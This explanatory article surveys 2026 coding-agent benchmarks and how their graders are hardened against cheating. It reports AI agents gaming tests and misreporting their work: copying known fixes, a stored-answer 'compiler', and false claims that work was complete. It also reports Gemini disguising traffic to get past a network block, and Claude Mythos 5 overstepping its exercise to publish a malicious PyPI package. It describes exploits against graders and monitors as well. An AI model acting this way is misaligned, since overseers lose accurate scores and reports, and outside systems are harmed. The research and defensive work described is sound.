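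Vetto still has agents do most of the work. Researchers choose the programs, and an agent scores how suitable each one is. Five frontier models then write tests in a total of up to 15 separate attempts, and a further step removes redundant tests. Using several models should help, because a single model tends to miss the same things every time.

At each stage, Vetto uses a "judge" agent to look for problems and a "doctor" agent to repair them, and then the judge checks again. Other agents try to cheat on the task. If the repairs keep failing, a person inspects the task and either fixes it, gives the doctor instructions or rejects it. People also make the final decision on every task, and their findings become criteria for the judges.

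### Experts write recipes, an agent writes the tests

The agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests could run a finished program to see what was correct. Most requests for new features don't come with a finished program. In Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel AI released in early July 2026 with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, experts supply the knowledge of what is correct.

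Senior SWE-Bench has 100 tasks, half of them private, drawn from pull requests in 12 projects. Snorkel AI used changes from February 2026 or later, mostly by authors with at least 100 commits in the project, and sometimes combined several changes into one task. Tasks about bug fixes and performance problems have tests written in advance. Feature requests are short and leave many choices open, so an expert writes a recipe that a validation agent turns into tests for each submission.

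In a July talk, Ehrenberg, who leads the project, described a task that involves making Harbor, a tool for running agent evaluations, handle tasks with several steps. Harbor's developers put the steps in a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well. The recipe explains how to check that the steps run in order and that their scores combine correctly. The validation agent reads the submitted code to find the folder's name, then writes a script that uses it. A fixed test checks that old single-step tasks still work, since their format is already known.

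A model then reviews the script and can send it back for revision, or discard the trial if the script is invalid or seems to help the solution pass. The approved script runs like any other test, without a model deciding the result. FrontierCode also adapts tests to the names an agent chose, but it starts from finished tests, whereas the test-writing agent here writes new ones from instructions.

Snorkel AI first assumed that a strong coding agent could write the tests from a single prompt, but the agent made many different kinds of mistakes. Most of the development work went into deciding what the experts' recipes had to contain and improving the revision step. The experts also needed a rule for what a test may fairly require. Ehrenberg allows tests to check three things: behaviour requested in the prompt, conventions of the codebase that affect how it works, and general good practice with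 no defensible alternative. A solution may fail for inventing its own login system when the project already has one, or for returning 20 million records at once, but not for naming a folder `phases`.

### How reliable is the validation agent?

Snorkel AI tests each feature task by running validation three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty patch. It rejects the task if the reference solution ever fails. The rule for the empty patch uses a measure that normally means passing all three runs, so, read literally, Snorkel could keep a task even if the empty patch passed once or twice. Snorkel discards fewer than 5% of trials. Validation adds a median of 11% to the running time and 6% to the token cost.

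Three runs can expose a badly broken recipe but will often miss a moderately unreliable one. If the validation agent wrongly fails a correct solution 10% of the time, the reference will still pass all three runs 73% of the time. The two test cases are also the easiest to grade, because experts wrote the recipe with the reference at hand and an empty patch does nothing. The grader is more likely to misjudge a sound solution with an unusual design or one that is nearly right. Snorkel AI says it also tries multiple reference solutions, which is a better check on how the grader handles unusual designs.

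*SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in 200 web applications, reports error rates for a similar kind of grader, an agent that follows a written test to operate each application in a browser. When checking for the target bug, two such graders passed 99.8% of the reference fixes and less than 1% of the buggy versions, at $0.16 to $0.64 per task. These results are excellent, but people had first reproduced every bug by hand, confirmed that the reference fixed it and walked through the tests. The figures also cover only versions whose correct verdict was already known.

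To check whether tasks are possible, Snorkel gives agents a guided version of each prompt with extra hints. By July, agents had solved all but about five tasks this way. With the normal, shorter prompt, about half of the tasks still had no solution that met every standard. A guided success shows that the grader accepts a solution other than the reference, but it doesn't show that the normal prompt was fair, because the hints may supply what that prompt should have included.

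### When the taste scores moved

Senior SWE-Bench counts a solution as a "basic" solve if it passes all the behavioural tests. To count as "tasteful", it must also satisfy a task rubric, avoid bloat and score above 2 out of 5 from two model judges, which compare it with the reference solution and the project's conventions. Snorkel calibrated the judges against human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest leaderboard with 39.3% tasteful and 61.8% basic solves, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8% and 60%.

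Scores for older models have changed since Ehrenberg reported them on 7 July:

| Model | Basic, July | Basic, latest | Tasteful, July | Tasteful, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 53.7% | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 44.2% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 52.6% | 15.9% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.5's tasteful score nearly doubled while its basic score fell. The July scores covered 88 tasks, and the latest ones are consistent with a total of 95. If that total is right, GPT-5.5 had 50 basic solves both times but went from 14 tasteful solves to 28. Seven more tasks can't add 14 solves, so the tasks, the quality grading or the model's runs must also have changed. GPT-5.5 also went from nine points behind Opus 4.8 to one point behind. The latest scores make it much less certain that GPT-5.5 writes working but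 ugly code, which a reader could have concluded in July.

### People notice what the checks weren't looking for

Senior SWE-Bench originally allowed internet access because setting up software is part of the work, and fewer than 1% of the first trials showed signs of reward hacking. Ehrenberg's team then read a sample of agents' records by hand, looking for remarks about hidden tests and other signs that an agent had detected it was in a benchmark. They used the examples to instruct a model to check the remaining records. That model found such signs in 49% of Claude Fable 5's trials and 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. In one trial, Fable 5 identified a task as coming from the photo application Immich and checked whether it could get online to see the real change.

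The team restricted agents to a short list of approved sites and limited the leaderboard to the 88 tasks that no agent had successfully gamed. But an agent that can't reach GitHub may still be able to install a published package of the same project from an approved site and copy the answer out of it.

The model could check every trial, which people could not have done, but people had to show it what to look for. The same was true of the recipes. Agents worked best in these projects when running the code would expose their mistakes. For example, a program that doesn't compile won't start, and a test that records the wrong output fails on the original. Running the code could not show that testing seqtk's undocumented commands was unfair, that `phases` was as good a name as `steps`, or whether reading a library's code is cheating. If a team has few experts, their time is better spent settling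 those questions than writing 770 tests by hand.

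## Multi-step SWE: keeping the agent away from the grader

Even a benchmark with clear prompts and fair tests can produce misleading scores if agents can look up the answers or interfere with the grading. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both problems in 2025 when it searched the records of its own tests. It calls looking up the answer "solution contamination" and fooling an automatic grader "grader gaming". CAISI's *Background* to these findings defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, not by what the model understood, because the score is misleading either way.

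Looking up answers can account for a large part of a score. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the drop was only about 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one.

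Multi-step SWE, which the company Klavis AI released in November 2026, has defences against both problems. These are necessary because its agents work for many hours and its graders have to run whatever the agents write.

### Long chains of work

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, wanted to know whether agents can keep building on their own code. Each of their 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, 574 in all. The agent gets two to four hours per step and starts each one with the code it left at the end of the last, so a poor early decision can cause trouble much later. There are four kinds of work:

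| Kind of work | Tasks | What each step requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | Make another part of a library faster without changing its output | The cryptography library BoringSSL |
| New features | 18 | Add what a project added in a later release | A client for the anonymity network Tor |
| Version upgrade | 20 | Follow the next version of a language or standard | An interpreter for the Lua language, from Lua 5.1 to 5.5 |
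| Migration | 13 | Move an old project to newer tools and keep its behaviour | The web application CityVoice, from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 |

For every step, the team used an existing reference for correct behaviour, such as a language manual, a project's release notes or the original program. It gave the agent this material or cited it in the prompt and, where possible, built the grader from it too. The Lua grader, for example, runs the official Lua test suite. This should prevent most of the mismatches between prompt and tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, because neither the prompt nor the tests depend on one developer's fix.

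Software engineers with at least five years of experience reviewed every task twice. In the initial review, they checked whether each step was a real unit of progress, whether the instructions covered everything the grader would check, and whether the time limit was reasonable. In the final review, they compared the instructions with the finished grader and looked for ways to pass without doing the work.

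### Treating submitted code as hostile

A grader has to run the agent's program to test it, which gives the program a chance to interfere with the grading. Like SWE-Bench Pro V2, Multi-step SWE copies the agent's work into a separate container for grading. The submitted code still runs inside that container, so Zeng, Liu and Lin added further barriers there.

Suppose one step is to write a bill-splitting program, and the grader has a file with the correct shares for 500 bills. The grader builds the program from the agent's source code, ignoring any already built program in the agent's folder, so that it tests what the agent wrote. It runs the program under a restricted user account that can't open the file of correct shares or change the recorded score. Before calculating the score, it stops every process the agent's code has started.

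A step also scores zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected or if grading takes too long. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by keeping difficult tests from running. But a fault in the grader then looks like a failure by the agent, as happened in the original SWE-Bench Pro when its grader ran out of memory.

Optimisation tasks need extra protection because the agent could tamper with the timing or return stored answers. The grader builds its own timing program and checks that it is timing the function the library actually uses. It also generates new inputs during grading, using one set to test correctness and another to measure speed.

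The official test suites for version upgrades are public, so a model may have memorised the expected outputs. To counter this, the graders also use altered versions of the tests. In a task about the Ethereum blockchain, for example, the team changed account balances and the limits on how much computation a transaction may use. The remembered outputs are then wrong, but an agent that has implemented the rules correctly will still pass.

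The team also had to stop agents from passing off existing software as their own. One task is to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a format for exchanging data. The grader searches the agent's files for the official compiler, because using it would defeat the purpose of the task, even though a working developer would sensibly do so. In the PHP and Ruby tasks, the grader also compares the structure of the agent's code with the official version, which can reveal copying even if the agent has renamed everything.

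Checks for copying can produce false alarms, because two programs that do the same job will share some ordinary lines. In one optimisation task, a median of 9% of the lines that agents added also appeared somewhere in the original project, and the highest share was 21%. Comparing only the corresponding files lowered the median to 0.2%. This suggests that the agents mostly wrote their own code, though the comparison would miss copied lines that agents had reformatted.

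### Closing the network

In 56 of the tasks, the agent can connect only to the service that runs its model. The 13 migration tasks allow internet access, probably because moving to newer tools requires downloading them. This protects the grader less well, because the agent could look up the benchmark's public graders or a migrated version of the project that someone may already have published.

Evaluators disagree about how much access agents should have. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents mostly used the internet to install software packages. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but allows package installation and some approved sites in cybersecurity tests.

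Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, separates the grader from the agents but gives them internet access so that they can use all their normal tools. Its makers tell agents not to look for solutions online, and call this "surprisingly effective". But Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* said that looking up solutions online was the loophole agents used most often, and announced that a model would review every passing run.

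A technical block can work even when the agent ignores instructions. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues saw Gemini disguise a request for outside software as traffic to its own model service, and the block still stopped it. Instructions are still useful when some online research is acceptable, because an honest agent can learn from them what is allowed.

### Attacking the graders before release

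During development, Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own graders with submissions designed to earn credit without doing the work. ExpertCrowd-SWE also uses cheating solutions to test the graders of individual tasks, but the Multi-step SWE team attacked the infrastructure around the tests as well.

Several attacks worked against early versions. One changed the recorded score, and another gave the submitted program access to expected outputs. In the BoringSSL task, a function that stored earlier results appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now varies the input on every timed call. After each successful attack, the team added a check, then tested it against the same attack and the reference solutions. This is good practice, but a team attacking its own graders may overlook the same weaknesses it overlooked when building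 them.

### Few agents finish a whole chain

Nine models attempted every task four times. A run solved its task only if it earned full credit on every step:

| Model | Runs that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
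| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. The top two models are practically tied, separated by two runs out of 276.

If steps were independent, an agent that passes 56.8% of them would finish an eight-step task about 1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better because successful steps tend to occur together in the same task. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps probably explain part of this difference, but some tasks are also harder throughout. The team plans to separate the two causes by starting agents from the reference solution at each step.

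Requiring every step to pass makes cheating less effective, because an agent that fools one grader still has to get past the others. It also increases false rejections, as FrontierCode's blockers do, because a single grading error can fail the whole task. The 38 tasks that no agent has completed are therefore the ones most worth checking for such errors.

Some of the difficulty comes from how the team defined success. To pass an optimisation step, the agent's code must achieve a greater speed-up than the one measured for the reference solution. A solution that only matches the reference could therefore pass or fail because of small variations in timing. In 88.2% of the failed optimisation steps, the agent's code gave correct results but wasn't fast enough.

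Agents usually stopped well before their time ran out, and their reports were a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no remaining problems. Steps with such reports still failed 57% of the time, only slightly less than the 65% failure rate for all steps.

Many agents tested their work only against their own understanding of the task or the few public tests. In one web page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

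### Ten benchmarks under attack

Many popular benchmarks have weaker defences than Multi-step SWE. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to search for weaknesses in how a benchmark grades its tasks. BenchJack then tests whether those weaknesses matter in practice by trying to earn credit without doing any of the work.

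The team's audit, published in May 2026, found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the original SWE-Bench Pro. BenchJack could game all ten and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. The audit measured how far the graders could be exploited, not how often agents exploit them, so it doesn't show that published scores were fake. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so one flaw in shared grading software can do more damage than dozens of badly written tests.

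The team turned its findings into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions:

| Category | Questions | What benchmark makers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | The grader and the answers are out of the agent's reach |
| Input handling | 4 | The grader treats an agent's answer as data and never runs it as part of its own code |
| Model judges | 5 | A judge can't mistake the agent's text for instructions |
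| Scoring | 5 | Loose text matching doesn't accept wrong answers, and crashed tasks still count |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | The grader really checks every task, and an empty answer scores zero |
| Permissions | 5 | The agent has only the access it needs, including to the internet |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Somebody has reviewed the scoring code as an attacker would and attacked the whole system |

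A benchmark could pass every item on the checklist and still have vague prompts or tests that accept only one design. The checklist covers security, so it can supplement expert review of the tasks but can't replace it.

### When a patch isn't enough

Wang, Li and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks, and BenchJack attacked them again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round, the share of tasks it could game had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The share on those four had started near 100%, except on AgentBench, where it started below 90%. Three rounds of repair cut it to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop computer use.

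SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to game after repairs because of where grading took place. If an agent's code runs in the same environment as the grader and with the same permissions, the agent may be able to change or avoid any new check. The makers have to move grading out of that environment, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro V2.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much this move helps. They separated the grader from the agent on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, using a fairly weak model. The table shows how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 could game each version:

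| Type of attempt | Original | Separate grader | Separate grader and repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published examples of exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt that passes | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the grader from the agent did the most to stop attacks based on published exploits. When the team made the repairs without this separation, those attacks still succeeded 82.0% of the time. Repeated repair also helped, because each fix exposed the next weakness. On one task, Opus 5 cheated in all three attempts after a single repair based on attacks collected in advance, but failed to cheat in all three attempts after the team had repaired the task repeatedly.

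The third row shows a risk for public benchmarks. Even after all the repairs, an attacker who could read the grader's code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Multi-step SWE's graders are different and possibly stronger, but its makers publish them so that outsiders can report mistakes, and future models may learn their details in training.

### Making sure honest work still passes

BenchJack's repair loop stops when the tool can't find another working attack or when the remaining flaws need a redesign. The falling share of gameable tasks doesn't show that the repaired benchmarks are fair, because a grader that rejected every submission would also withstand every attack.

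In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues added a third agent that tries to solve the task honestly after each repair, to check that legitimate solutions still work. To save money on one benchmark, they checked the repairs only against reference solutions. One repair then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code along with the real exploits, and the check missed the problem because the reference solutions didn't compile code that way.

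Zeng, Zhong and colleagues later checked repairs more strictly. A reviewing model examined each repair, the grader had to accept earlier honest solutions, and a new agent had to solve the task without seeing those solutions. In one case, all 11 earlier solutions passed, but the new agent's solution failed because the grader no longer received a file it needed. The repairing agent restored the file and kept the grader's protection against cheating. Without any of these checks, the pass rate for honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 fell to 71.2%, although the graders were slightly harder to game.

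Much of this work doesn't need a person, but an agent testing a repair can reveal a false rejection only if it happens to write a correct solution that the grader rejects. If models tend to solve a task the same way, they may never try the design a human developer would choose. The engineers who solved repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks without seeing the reference solution provided a more independent check.

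Having engineers attempt every step of Multi-step SWE would be very expensive, because the reference solution for an opening step can exceed 40,000 lines. The benchmark's use of established test suites partly substitutes for this, since some of those suites, including Ethereum's, are meant to check independent implementations of the same standard. Engineers could still try a sample of the shorter steps, starting with those that no agent has passed.

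As with ProgramBench, people have to decide what counts as cheating. CAISI once told agents not to look up any additional information about the software flaw they were supposed to exploit. Its staff later decided that agents could download the program's source code but not a published attack, since human security researchers often download source code. The clearer rules reduced false alarms from the models that review CAISI's records. CAISI compares several reviewing models and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a rule may be unclear.

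Human checks can also show how far to trust such reviewers. Zhong and colleagues examined the first 49 tasks their judge had flagged for cheating and found no false alarms. If 6% of the judge's flags were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no false alarms only about one time in 20. But checking only flagged tasks can't reveal cheating that the judge missed. The total number of gameable tasks is also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues counted 323 out of 1,968, while the October paper by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues counts 409 out of 1,860, even though both list the same number of cheating runs.

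People sometimes notice problems that nobody had designed a check for. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how staff at the AI company Poolside found one Monday that a model's SWE-Bench Pro score had jumped by 20% over the weekend, to about 64%. Other benchmarks showed no such improvement, so the staff suspected cheating and found that the model was copying fixes from the project history. They removed the history, read a sample of the new runs and found that the model was still cheating, in less obvious ways.

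## SpecBench: testing whether agents game their tests

Gaming makes the score on a test of ability misleading, but researchers can also measure gaming itself. The benchmark then tests alignment, meaning whether a model does what its user wants. In May 2026, the company Weco AI released SpecBench, a benchmark of this kind for coding agents.

The two kinds of test need different evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that ordinary searching can make a score misleading without breaking any rule. But an agent that copies the bill-splitting fix after finding it this way has misbehaved only if it had reason to know that the user wanted it to work alone, since many users would be glad to have the published fix.

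### Stating what the user wanted

An alignment test therefore needs a trustworthy account of what the user intended, and the agent must be able to work out that intention. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built for CAIS. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, contains a clue to a forbidden shortcut and defines the act that counts as cheating. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, because agents have good reasons to look around. The task also has to seem possible. If the tests plainly contradict the instructions, an agent may reasonably repair the tests and tell the user.

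One sentence in the prompt can change how often an agent games a test. In a chess task, an agent could secretly consult a chess program. When the prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which no model can do by its own play, GPT-6 Astra consulted the program in 90% of 20 games. When the prompt instead mentioned playing ability against other players, the rate fell to 15%. In many of the games with the first prompt, the agent may have consulted the program because it didn't know what the user would accept.

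An explicit ban removes the doubt but changes what the test measures. Astra's average score across CheatBench's ten kinds of work fell from 47% to 4% when Phan and colleagues added an instruction to solve the problem itself. This shows that Astra follows such an instruction, but users rarely list everything they would object to.

In CheatBench's coding tasks, an agent cheats if it looks for the existing fix, for instance in the project history. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 68% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 10%, while GPT-6 Sol never did. But Sol scored 72% across all ten kinds of work, so good behaviour on coding tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

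### How SpecBench measures gaming

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) infers gaming from test results instead of defining a forbidden act. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program from a specification and some unfinished starter code. The reference solutions range from a 1,500-line parser for the JSON data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel.

Each visible test checks one feature, and the agent can run these tests as often as it likes. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, so the hidden tests are meant to add no new requirements. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and its reference solution passes them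 all.

The measure of gaming is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Suppose the task is to write a bill-splitting program that handles tips, discounts and refunds. It has 20 visible tests of single features and 40 hidden tests of combinations, such as a refund on a discounted bill. One agent passes 19 visible tests (95%) and 24 hidden ones (60%), so its gap is 35 percentage points. A second agent passes 12 visible tests (60%) and the same 24 hidden ones, so its gap is zero. By this measure the second agent did not game the tests at all, even though its program handles single features worse than the first agent's and combinations no better.

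### Larger programs, larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. A separate search program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements and selected which version to develop further. The experiments took about 2,000 runs and cost nearly $39,000.

Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible score under all three search methods. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps, and giving agents more rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap.

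The best-known result is that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 is the figure in the paper's abstract, but the body has 27). If this gap were 15 points for a 3,000-line program, the trend would put it at about 43 points for a 30,000-line one.

Code size is a rough guide, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). Part of the trend may also come from the programming language or the type of program, since seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines use Python and the largest tasks use C or Go.

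### Does the gap count honest failures?

Four programs show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex, final version | 97% | 0% | 97 | It stored the answers to the visible tests |
| C compiler by Codex, earlier version | 53% | 43% | 10 | It was a real compiler but incomplete |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features worked separately but not together |
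| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | It accepted invalid programs |

The first is plainly gaming. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and printed the saved answer. Codex had earlier written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the researchers' own search program selected the table instead because the table passed more visible tests.

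The database, by contrast, had separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues write that this is not deliberate reward hacking, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. So most of what their formula counts as gaming is closer to ordinary bad engineering.

SpecBench also tried showing agents tests that combine features. If agents had been doing only what the visible tests demanded, this should have narrowed the gap between their visible and hidden test scores. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it rose by 25 on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. The researchers suspect that some combinations are hard to get right. The database result is also uncertain, because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points.

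Claude's C Compiler is a useful comparison because a person supervised its development and nobody built it against SpecBench's tests. Its gap of 14.5 points therefore cannot be the result of gaming them. Most of its failures came from hidden tests that require a compiler to reject invalid code. These make up 61 of the 299 hidden tests, while the visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected no invalid ones would have a gap of about 20 points.

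The gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not of whether the agent intended to game them. Experienced developers could build some of the programs from the same specifications and visible tests to show how large a gap to expect from honest work. Zhao and colleagues report no such baseline.

### Gaming that hidden tests miss

An agent can also pass every behavioural test without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a library that other developers could reuse. Testing a library requires running a small demonstration program that uses it. In 7 of the 12 runs where agents could run the 222 tests, they put at least one tested feature directly into the demonstration program and left the library's version unused or missing.

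One run passed 221 tests without any library, yet the agent reported that it had built the components. Ma and colleagues found this by reading the code. More hidden tests of the same demonstration would not have exposed it. They then confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the library. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after they switched off the library's resizing code.

They don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and the agents never saw the tests' source code. It does fit the broader definition of earning a high score without doing the intended work. Either way, the user had explicitly requested reusable parts, so it is clear that the agent failed, whatever its motives.

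Other researchers look for direct evidence of gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants solutions and hidden tests where agents can find them and records when an agent opens them. Every recorded case is real cheating, but the method misses other kinds, so its rates are a lower bound on how often agents cheat.

What an agent writes during a run can help show whether it gamed the test knowingly or made an honest mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 machine-learning runs that two model judges had labelled as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59%), the agent had named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In the other 41%, the agent may have made an honest mistake or not mentioned what it knew.

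### TRACE: engineers check the examples

Models now do most of the reading of these records. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced a dataset called TRACE in January to test how well models detect reward hacking. It consists of fictional coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some contain no reward hacking, and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds, ranging from deleting a failing test to padding code with comments.

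Three software engineers independently judged whether each session was realistic and whether it contained reward hacking and, if so, what kind and how hard it was to spot. They accepted about 81% of the sessions. The final set has 517, so they probably rejected about 120. Of the 517 sessions, 249 are honest.

Deshpande and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.82 for the type of hack and 0.776 for whether there was one. The score is Cohen's kappa,

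$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. About half of TRACE's runs contain a hack, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.776 then means that they agreed on roughly 89% of runs.

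OpenAI's 2024 reviewers agreed much less, scoring 0.41 on a similar scale when they judged tests. But TRACE's engineers had an easier job, because a model had written each hack to fit a known category. The researchers also removed runs on which the engineers strongly disagreed about realism. They don't explain whether they calculated kappa before or after this, or how they combined three people's labels in a measure designed for two.

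### How well models spot the hacks

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one run at a time and 63% when it compared runs in groups. These are macro F1 scores, which combine missed hacks and false alarms and give equal weight to honest and dishonest runs, so they are not the share of hacks it caught. On TRACE's mix of runs, a coin toss would score about 50%.

A detector can score below a coin toss and still be useful. One that caught an eighth of the hacks and never flagged an honest agent would score about 45%, yet every agent it flagged would have cheated. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this, with no false alarms but many missed hacks, so it would be a poor tool for estimating how often agents cheat. The models tested were the leading ones in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

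Some of the misses depended on what the user wanted. Models often judged a run clean because the user in it had accepted the result or the agent had disclosed its shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as bad engineering. TRACE counts these as errors, but its categories include slow algorithms and unused imports, which honest programmers produce too. Claude was even instructed, when generating the hacks, to make the agent seem unaware of the problem. The results of a detector that looks for deliberate cheating would therefore differ from some of the labels for a good reason.

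### When an agent thinks it is being tested

Even a perfect detector can report only what an agent did in the test. A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

The most worrying of the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is relevant to the risk of behaviour worse than gaming tests. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

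Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

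In July, Anthropic explained the incidents as honest confusion. It withdrew that explanation in September, conceding that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

The model's explanations also misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. But reasoning is often valuable evidence. *Truthgate* (2026) cites earlier research in which a monitor caught 95% of two kinds of coding hack with the reasoning and 60% without it. Evaluators may need to judge each run both with and without the reasoning.

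### Why realism is hard to test

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's output had described its surroundings as fake in some way. This time the description was correct, so the results can't show how often the model would do the same to a real system.

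Anthropic also gave agents ordinary software engineering, data and operations tasks that they could not finish without crossing the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The result for Mythos 5.1 is encouraging, but the model may have stayed within the limits only because the tasks looked like a test.

Evidence from other 2026 studies is mixed. On CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of runs in which they voiced suspicion that the task was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others, so suspicion doesn't guarantee good behaviour. This doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, because the agents most likely to voice it may also be the most likely to cheat. The figures also include tasks other than coding.

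An agent's behaviour may also depend on what it thinks the test is for. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 decided it was in a test of ability, so it tried routes outside its task. However, the researchers don't think awareness of testing was the main cause of the behaviour they saw.

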